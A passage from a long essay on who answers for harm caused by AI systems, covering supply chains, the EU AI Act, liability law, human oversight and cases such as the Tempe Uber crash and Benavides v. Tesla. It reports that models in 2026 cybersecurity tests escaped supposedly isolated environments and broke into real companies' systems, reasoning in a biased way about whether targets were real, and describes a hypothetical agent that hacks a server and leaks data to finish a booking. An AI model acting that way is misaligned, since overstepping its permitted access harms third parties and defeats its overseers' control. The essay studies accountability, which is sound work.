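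Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame would also be 1/6 for the gunman, but degrees of blame need not add up to 1. It may be sensible to limit blame by foresight and to require completeness when dividing a bill, but applying both rules to the same number creates the contradiction.

The proof sketch has another weak step. It shows that members of the loop have limited information about what an autonomous agent believes, and infers that they can't predict the outcome with high probability. But a doctor who knows nothing about an AI system's reasoning can still predict a result that occurs 99% of the time.

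### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered outside organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had told the models to attack real companies, so these cases look like good candidates for a responsibility gap.

OpenAI had set up its own test environment, which it intended to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got out in July through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. There had been warnings, although nobody could have predicted that exact route. In late May an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet against the rules and exchange messages with other agents. OpenAI's technical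 report says that a security alert on 27 June led staff to similar activity in a hacking test, and that they advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the leaders handling the response did not realise how significant the messages were. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the models compromised Hugging Face's systems within a week.

OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It now says that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, uses "could have" in an almost identical sentence. "Should" comes closer to admitting fault than "could", which describes a missed opportunity. Hindsight can make people look more careless than they were, but the staff who investigated in June already knew what the agents were doing.

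Anthropic's models were working in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists precautions that either company could have taken, such as checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it left internet access on unintentionally and that one fictional target resembled a real company because of "human oversight".

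Irregular adds that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first review found six among 141,006 runs. A harm this rare is hard to foresee in any single run, but someone who plans more than 100,000 runs has to expect rare events.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it concluded instead that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. It had seen milder forms of both behaviours in earlier models, but its testing had not shown that they could become this severe. Anthropic therefore had reason to expect this kind of misbehaviour, though perhaps not its severity. It found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, which remains partly unexplained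 even though there is an organisation to answer for the harm.

The incidents also show why tracking is hard to establish. One Anthropic research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, apparently responding to the reason its makers cared about. But when researchers re-ran the model from points in the same episode, it usually continued the attack. Tracing is also difficult, because developers run these tests to find out what a model can do, so they can't fully understand it beforehand. They knew, however, that they lacked this understanding and that they had switched off some of the usual safeguards, which made sealing the environment more important.

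The companies differed in how much responsibility they accepted. In July, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This resembles Kiener's idea of making oneself answerable, although "as if" is not an admission of fault. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described "a failure of operational security". The company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, and its security drive that spring had overlooked tests run by outside firms. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, this was a gap in active responsibility.

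Meta's spokesperson attributed the company's incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Meta also promised a full retrospective. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) rejected the excuse in a letter, calling misconfigurations involving testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". A developer that hires a contractor still decides whether to give it a model with reduced safeguards, and what checks to require first.

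Google's models entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google learned of this in late July but made it public only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said disclosure had been unnecessary because the model did no damage and stopped once it recognised the mistake. A Google vice president said "the model acted appropriately". Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why a supposedly isolated test was connected to the internet. Google and Irregular could investigate that and answer for it, so a responsibility gap did not cause the public's long wait for an account.

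## The chain of actors from data supplier to user

The misunderstanding that left Anthropic's test environments open to the internet involved two companies, but most AI systems depend on many more. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated search of public documents that started from 36 developers of large models and found about 9,700 organisations that exchange data, models, computing power, money or staff. It describes the result as a network, since one company may supply another in one deal and buy from it in the next. The map omits private deals and is most complete around the large developers, so it would probably not show a small vendor's contract with a bank.

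### Six links and what each can fix

For a single decision, a simplified chain with six links is usually enough to work with.

| Link | What it controls | What it knows | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which records it keeps and sells | Where each record came from | A false record, for every customer at once |
| Model developer | The training data, the goal of the training and the tests | The model's design and test results | The way the model treats doubtful inputs |
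| System builder | The screens, the settings and the checks on inputs | How the parts fit together | A missing check or warning |
| Host | The computers and who has access to them | How much each customer uses the system, but often not what for | Outages and security holes |
| Deployer | Whether to use the system, for what, and with what limit | Its own customers and their complaints | Its decisions, its limit and its choice of supplier |
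| User | The instruction, or whether to accept an output | The case at hand | That one case, given enough time and authority |

In the mortgage case, the vendor is both the model developer and the system builder, and the loan officer is the user. A cloud company might host the model. The applicant is outside the chain, but was best placed to know that €10,000 of the debt belonged to someone else.

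The officer could have stopped one refusal, and the bank could make its officers check every file. Only the supplier can correct the record for all the lenders that buy it, so if the bank only reverses the refusal, the next lender will receive a record showing the same false debt.

### Why control and knowledge come apart

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) traces much of the difficulty to how companies now buy software. Customers used to install finished programs on their own machines. Now they often send data over the internet to a model that the provider runs and updates. The provider still controls the model but may not know what customers use it for, and customers can't inspect the model or stop an update.

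Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see the chain it belongs to. A company knows whom it deals with, and perhaps whom they deal with, but seldom much more. To assess a risk, someone has to know both how the system works and how people will use it, but in many chains nobody knows both. The chain can also change from one request to the next, for instance when a camera system detects a face and sends the picture to a second company to identify it.

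In the mortgage case, the supplier may know that it sometimes matches a debt to the wrong person. The vendor knows that its model treats every recorded debt as certain. Each might consider its own problem a minor limitation, and only someone who knows about both can see the danger. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) mentions such interactions as one reason risks go unnoticed, along with commercial secrecy and ignorance. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria are sensible, provided that knowledge includes what a company ought to have found out.

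Engineers often place responsibility elsewhere in the chain. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who work on AI at companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged AI could do harm, but often thought preventing it was someone else's job. One compared the work to making equipment that makes pipe, which a buyer then uses for gun barrels. Another, who had assembled a translation demo from existing parts, did not take full responsibility for the framework, which others had built. This engineer expected the next one to deal with any bias and thought "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". But a lead engineer near the end of a chain, whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients, was glad to have managers as a buffer between the engineers and the customers.

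Widder and Nafus attribute this partly to modularity, the practice of building software in parts that others can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it encourages engineers to treat everything outside their own part as out of scope. Some still found ways to act. One team that disliked a client's plan to track garment workers on video gave the project low priority until the client went away. Widder and Nafus found some interviewees through existing contacts, so the interviews show how engineers reason about responsibility but not how common each view is.

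Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would side with the engineer who held the client responsible. Burgess argues that whoever receives a service decides whether to rely on it, so the final choice and much of the responsibility lie furthest downstream. Burgess adds that the receiver can protect itself by using several suppliers. This is good advice for the bank, since a second supplier's records might well have exposed the false debt. Burgess's position is less convincing as a general rule because it assumes that the receiver can refuse. Cobbe and colleagues point out that small customers typically face take-it-or-leave-it contracts from large providers. The applicant, who is furthest downstream, had no say in which records the bank bought.

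*AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023), a summary of the interviews, suggests three remedies: stating more clearly who does which ethical task, strengthening contact between the links in the chain, or building systems without depending on modular chains. The EU's AI Act mostly takes the first approach.

### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The AI Act gives each role its own duties. The heaviest apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness, so they would cover the vendor's model. These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the starting date for this group of uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

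The vendor, as provider, has the most obligations. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Before selling the system, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets these requirements. For credit scoring, the vendor carries out this assessment itself, without an outside inspector. It then attaches the CE marking, the EU's sign of conformity, and registers the system. If the vendor later finds that the system breaks the rules, it must correct or withdraw the system.

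A vendor outside the EU may sell through an importer, and another firm may resell the system as a distributor. *Obligations of importers, distributors and deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2025) describes the duties of both as mainly verification. The importer checks that the provider has done its conformity assessment and the distributor checks for the CE marking, but neither has to test whether the model handles doubtful debts sensibly.

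The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets out the bank's duties as deployer. The bank must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell applicants that it uses such a system. If the bank has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk, it must stop using the system and alert the vendor and the authorities. A bank meets the general duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in financial services law.

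These duties do little about the false debt. The bank must make sure that the input data it controls is "relevant and sufficiently representative", but a set of records can be both and still list one person's debt under another's name. The Act also has no separate role for a company that sells records to a deployer. Its rules on suppliers concern those who provide parts or services for the high-risk system itself. The applicant would have to rely on data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate.

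### When the bank becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's purpose.

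Schnurr works through several changes that a retailer might make to a hiring system. Similar changes at the bank would give roughly these results.

| Change | Does the bank become the provider? |
|---|---|
| The bank offers the vendor's model under its own brand | Yes, though the two firms may divide the work by contract |
| The bank has a general-purpose chatbot rank mortgage applicants | Yes, because the chatbot now has a high-risk purpose |
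| The bank adds an analysis of video interviews | Probably, unless the vendor's assessment covered it |
| The bank retrains the model on its recent loans | Unclear, especially if accuracy shifts between groups of applicants |
| The bank raises its limit from 10% to 12% in the vendor's settings | Unclear, but less likely if the assessment allowed for such changes |
| The vendor installs a new version of the model | No, but the vendor may need a new conformity assessment |

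The vendor can therefore let its customers adjust the system freely by covering many possible settings in its original assessment. If that assessment is narrow, the same adjustments could make a customer the provider.

Cobbe and colleagues criticised an early draft of the Act for this transfer of duties. Under that draft, a company several steps from the model's production could become responsible for training and testing it had never seen, while the developer would have no obligations. The law now partly addresses this criticism. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. The July 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing.

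However, a provider that has clearly said its system must not become high-risk does not owe this help. A chatbot company could say this in its terms. If a bank then used the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, the bank would take on a provider's duties without having the chatbot company's documents. That seems fair to the chatbot company, since the bank ignored a clear warning, but it leaves the applicants subject to a system that nobody can properly assess.

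The Act also treats each system separately. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how closely to monitor them afterwards. The first vendor improves its program within the limits of its approved plan, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the second program starts to miss patients who are getting worse, even though both vendors may have followed the rules.

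### Who pays in Europe

The AI Act provides for fines but gives people no right to compensation. Compensation depends on other laws, and the largest recent change to these is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The directive requires manufacturers to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody proves they were careless. Software, including AI systems that run over the internet, now counts as a product.

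Suppose a patient in Schnurr's hospital suffers an injury because the second program raised no alarm. The patient must still show a defect, the injury and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but the directive forbids contract terms that limit its liability to the injured person.

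The refused applicant would get no compensation under this directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and lost or corrupted private data. A refused mortgage is a purely financial loss, which the directive's introduction excludes from liability.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, came closer. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who sue under national laws that require fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive might not have helped the applicant anyway, because its introduction excluded cases in which a system only advises a person who then makes the decision. The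 bank could have said that its loan officer decided.

The applicant's best claim is probably under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, including the rule on accuracy. If the supplier and the bank were both responsible for the same unlawful processing, the applicant could claim the full amount from either, and whoever paid could recover a share from the other.

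### Suing the vendor in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so claimants use older rules. In a negligence claim, they must show that a company failed to take reasonable care, for instance in choosing a vendor, testing a system or monitoring its performance. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the standard of care will probably rise as good practice becomes established, so conduct that looks reasonable now may later count as negligent. In a product liability claim, they might argue that the vendor could have chosen a safer design or given a better warning. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a federal court in Florida let such claims against a chatbot company go forward in 2025. Neither kind of claim suits the mortgage case well, because American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely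 financial losses in such claims.

Agency law covers people and companies that act on behalf of others. Dickinson Wright, a law firm, notes that an influential summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not an agent. A company that supplies a program may still be an agent, which is the issue in *Mobley v. Workday*.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's screening software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly given it their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination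 claim. In its November 2026 account, Dickinson Wright describes a claim that the court has allowed to proceed and reports no finding that the software discriminated.

The alleged agent in the ruling is Workday, although the Mondaq article presents the question as whether Workday's AI tools could act as the employer's agent. Workday can explain its design choices, change the software and pay damages. If the agency theory succeeds, a vendor that takes over part of a decision could no longer leave all the liability with its customers. But the theory relies on employment laws that extend to an employer's agents, and a vendor in another field might not face a similar law. The theory also wouldn't cover the false debt, since a mistaken record is not in itself discrimination.

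### Proposals from 2026

Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, wants courts to trace a harm back through five layers of human choice. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, lists them as the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care people take of the system afterwards. At each layer, a court would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility.

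In the mortgage case, the vendor chose to predict defaults without regard to the quality of the records, and the bank chose the 10% limit and how its officers would check files. The scheme works less well for the data supplier. The layer on training includes the selection of data, but the false debt entered the system long after training, when the bank looked up the applicant. Hilbert recognises that the contributions in a supply chain can be hard to separate, and points to American law on hazardous waste, under which one polluter may have to pay for the whole clean-up if nobody can divide the harm. He also suggests that when foreseeable harm occurs, companies should have to show that they took adequate care, which would help claimants who can't see past the accountability horizon.

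In Singapore, a working group of lawyers and technologists published a discussion paper on AI agents in May 2026. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, written for The Business Times by the technology chief of Singapore's GovTech agency, illustrates the same problems with an example. A user tells an agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's information. The agent's reasoning shows that it would normally have checked with her first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up. A victim trying to establish fault would have to find out whether the cause was the instruction, the deployer's safety rules or the model's training, and would need logs and code that belong to several companies.

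One alternative is to make certain companies pay for harm regardless of fault. The article objects that a company that tested its agent thoroughly would be just as liable as one that didn't, so it would have no reason to test. But a company whose testing prevents accidents would pay less often, which is a good reason to test. The objection holds only for harm that the company could not have prevented.

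Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a model that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard took from medieval English law on animals. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, with low risk and a clear owner. A system that ranks emergency patients is a pit bull, which has an owner but needs closer regulation. Freely copied models are foxes, and dangerous systems that nobody controls are wolves. Weinstock suggests insurance pools for harm that nobody can trace, and digital "dog tags" that would identify an agent's owner and permissions.

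The scheme is useful for deciding which systems need attention first, but less useful for dividing responsibility within a chain. A dog usually has one owner, whereas the credit model has a vendor that designed it, a bank that uses it and perhaps a host that runs it. The magazine's example of a wolf, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, is also doubtful, because the company that built and ran them is known.

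The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act is narrower and would not affect a refused mortgage. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the bill on 1 October 2026, and it had not become law by early November. Dickinson Wright explains that it could expose the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when an agent hacks into something. Existing hacking laws generally require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Because the bill covers both builders and operators, it would make it harder for either to blame the other.

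### Contracts and losses that a party cannot prevent

Legislators are considering making developers liable, but some developers are using contracts to shift liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues cite Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 observation that software companies were already claiming strong ownership of their programs while denying responsibility for what the programs did. Companies that offer AI over the internet have kept the disclaimers and gained more control, because they can change or withdraw the service after the sale.

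Such terms bind only the parties that agree to them. The applicant can still sue the vendor if the law allows it, and a regulator can ignore the terms. But the terms may determine whether the vendor or the bank ultimately bears the loss.

Who bears the losses affects whether anyone fixes the problem. Suppose the vendor could add a check for doubtful debts for €50,000, and the check would prevent ten wrongful refusals that would each cost a bank €20,000 in compensation, or €200,000 in total. The vendor would add the check if it had to bear those losses, but if the contract leaves them with the banks, the vendor saves €50,000 by not adding it.

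The banks could solve this by paying for the check, but only if they knew it was missing and the vendor was willing to negotiate. The economist Ronald Coase argued that when bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient arrangement whoever is liable at first. But a bank that has signed a standard contract and can't see how the model treats doubtful records can do little except pay.

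It still makes sense for the bank to compensate the applicant first. The applicant then has one defendant that is easy to find, and the bank is better placed than the applicant to pursue the vendor and the supplier. The bank is also accountable for its own choices, such as which vendor it hired, what tests it asked for and which terms it accepted, because it can explain and defend them. But it cannot explain design decisions that the vendor made and kept secret. If the contract prevents the bank from recovering the money, the bank is in effect insuring the vendor, and the people who could correct the model have little reason to do so.

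A vendor can protect itself further by requiring human review of every decision, which is likely to become a common contract term, according to the Mondaq article. If the bank then tried to recover its losses, the vendor could reply that the loan officer had approved the refusal without the review that the contract required.

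## The person who approves the machine's decision

Approving a decision makes someone responsible for it only if they had a real chance to decide otherwise. A loan officer's approval of a refusal therefore supports a vendor's claim that the officer is responsible, but doesn't prove it. An operator needs at least five things to have a real chance to decide otherwise.

| Condition | What it means for the loan officer |
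|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes per file to read it and call the applicant |
| Information | The debts behind the score, their source, and something to compare them with |
| Skill | Knowing how the model treats doubtful records |
| Authority | The power to stop a refusal |
| No penalty | A bank that doesn't hold it against officers when they overrule the model |

Information and skill give an operator the knowledge that blame requires, and the other three give control. The officer was free to open the file, but if it held only the supplier's record, it would have shown debts of €14,000 and nothing odd. The officer needed the applicant's own list of debts to compare with that record.

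Suppose the bank expects an officer to clear 60 refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes. If confirming the debts takes 15 minutes, the officer can do so for only 32 applicants and has no time for the other 28. The officer would still be to blame for not opening an applicant's file, which takes a minute or two. But the bank would be to blame for a routine in which nearly half of all refusals go out with the debts unconfirmed.

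Penalties can also be informal. If the officer overrules the model's refusal and the borrower defaults, the officer is on record as having approved a bad loan. If the officer approves a wrongful refusal, the bank will probably never find out, so agreeing with the model is safer for the officer. The bank's duties as deployer under the AI Act cover skill and authority directly. They cover time only if the "support" that overseers must get includes it, and they don't mention penalties.

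### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation in a similar way, by taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane began to stall. They needed to lower the nose, but by then the angle was so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came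 back, as if he had made things worse.

The French investigators listed several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

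Elish gives the Therac-25 as an example of a failure that did not produce a crumple zone. Its operators could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned. By the time the press reported the overdoses, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She therefore expects operators to take the blame mainly just after a highly publicised accident.

Her evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage, but experiments have found something similar. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues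 feared that juries would be too lenient on faulty automation.

That result alone doesn't show that people blame drivers unfairly. Niek Beckers and colleagues came closer to showing this in 2022 with *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. Their participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but still blamed the driver more than the vehicle or its manufacturer.

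### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash.

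Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that her personal phone was streaming a video throughout the trip, and calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but by the NTSB's figures Vasquez didn't need to.

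People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and notes that it gets worse as the system gets better. Uber had two people in each test car until about five months before the crash, when it cut the number to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign blame, so that was left to prosecutors. In 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty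 to endangerment, a lesser offence, and that a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone while the show played on her own phone.

The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez had enough control to deserve some of the blame, unlike an operator who could have done nothing. But she alone faced a criminal penalty, even though Uber had given her a task that people predictably fail at and had removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no civil jury compared the company's fault with Vasquez's.

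### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury made such a comparison after an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

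In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. The jury set compensation at $129 million (The Express Tribune, 2025), which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and checked more effectively that drivers were paying attention. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reads the verdict as acceptance of both arguments. It also points out that the victims were bystanders. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault and sued Tesla over his own injuries would have got nothing.

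The split is consistent with Awad's experiment, since both sides made mistakes and the human got the larger share of the blame. But the punitive damages don't suggest that the jury was too lenient on the manufacturer. Awad's participants read short descriptions, while these jurors heard detailed evidence about how Tesla designed the system.

Uber paid Vasquez to watch the road, while McGee was a customer who testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Judge Beth Bloom cited this testimony before the trial as a reason McGee was not automatically the only one responsible. A company that leads operators to trust a system too much makes them less aware of the risk and takes on some of the responsibility for their inattention.

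Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, and Tesla appealed. The company says McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash. In November, it was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The jury's division of fault can't settle that question, because punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, and a company can behave recklessly even if someone else contributed more to the crash. The group's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant.

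### Professionals overseeing a biased system

Governments often require a person to approve an algorithm's decisions. Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, others require that a person be able to overrule the machine, and the strictest require "meaningful" human review.

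Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that most of this research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask. He thinks the policies therefore do little good, and that they also do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe and letting vendors and agencies shift blame onto junior staff. Green found the policy documents through searches and earlier literature, so they may not represent all such policies, but his argument depends more on the research about people.

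*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a later experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of whom belong to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany who work in human resources or in banking, the mortgage officer's field.

First, 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay money or keep it. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their choices had performed or how much that person had repaid.

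About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest got advice from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told the two advised groups which kind of model they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two models equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because some people overruled it in favour of the applicants they preferred. People who review a machine's decisions can therefore let its bias through and also add their own.

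These professionals had received a warning and had the authority to refuse the advice, but they also had a financial reason to follow it. The generic lending model predicted repayment correctly in about 92% of cases, compared with 85% for the fair one. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a system. Only 13 people took part in this stage, but their answers suggest that information and authority make little difference if employers reward people for agreeing with the system. The experiment did not include false records, so it did not measure how often a loan officer would notice someone else's debt.

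### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore or reverse the output;
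- stop the system.

The Act generally also requires two people to separately confirm any match made by a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, but it does not require a second person for a credit refusal.

A vendor could provide everything on this list with a training course, a warning and a button for overruling the model. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had something close to that. They saw how each characteristic affected the model's recommendation, received the warning, and could choose either applicant, but their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The evidence suggests that a company can easily supply the features in Article 14 without achieving the effective oversight they are meant to provide. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so much depends on whether regulators ask for proof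 that the oversight works.

### Designing and testing the check

Poor results from badly designed oversight don't show that all oversight fails. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car, so that the one in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the cameras began to address the failures of oversight, a cautious judgement about the design that did not measure how much better the operators performed.

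Airports measure screeners' performance with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. A bank could similarly mix 100 files with known false debts in with the ordinary ones. If its officers caught 30, the bank would know that they missed 70% of such errors. It could then give them more time, or show them the applicant's own list of debts, and test them again.

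Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they adopt an algorithm. They would have to justify using it at all, show that any human oversight they propose works, and win public approval. His proposal moves much of the responsibility from the person who approves each case to the people who designed the process.

AI agents make case-by-case approval even harder. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a researcher. If she approves every reply, she gains little from the agent, but if she reviews only the general pattern, she may discover too late that it has leaked a confidence. They propose that she set the agent's rules in advance, including when it must stop and ask her, then inspect its records and improve the rules.

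Baum and colleagues argue that a person must answer for what her agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Like Duff's driver, she owes an explanation before anyone can blame her. Their argument is philosophical and does not test whether people can write good enough rules. The traveller whose agent booked an early flight home could have told it to ask before cutting the trip short, but only if they had thought of that risk beforehand.

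## Explanation: what it is to say why a system decided as it did

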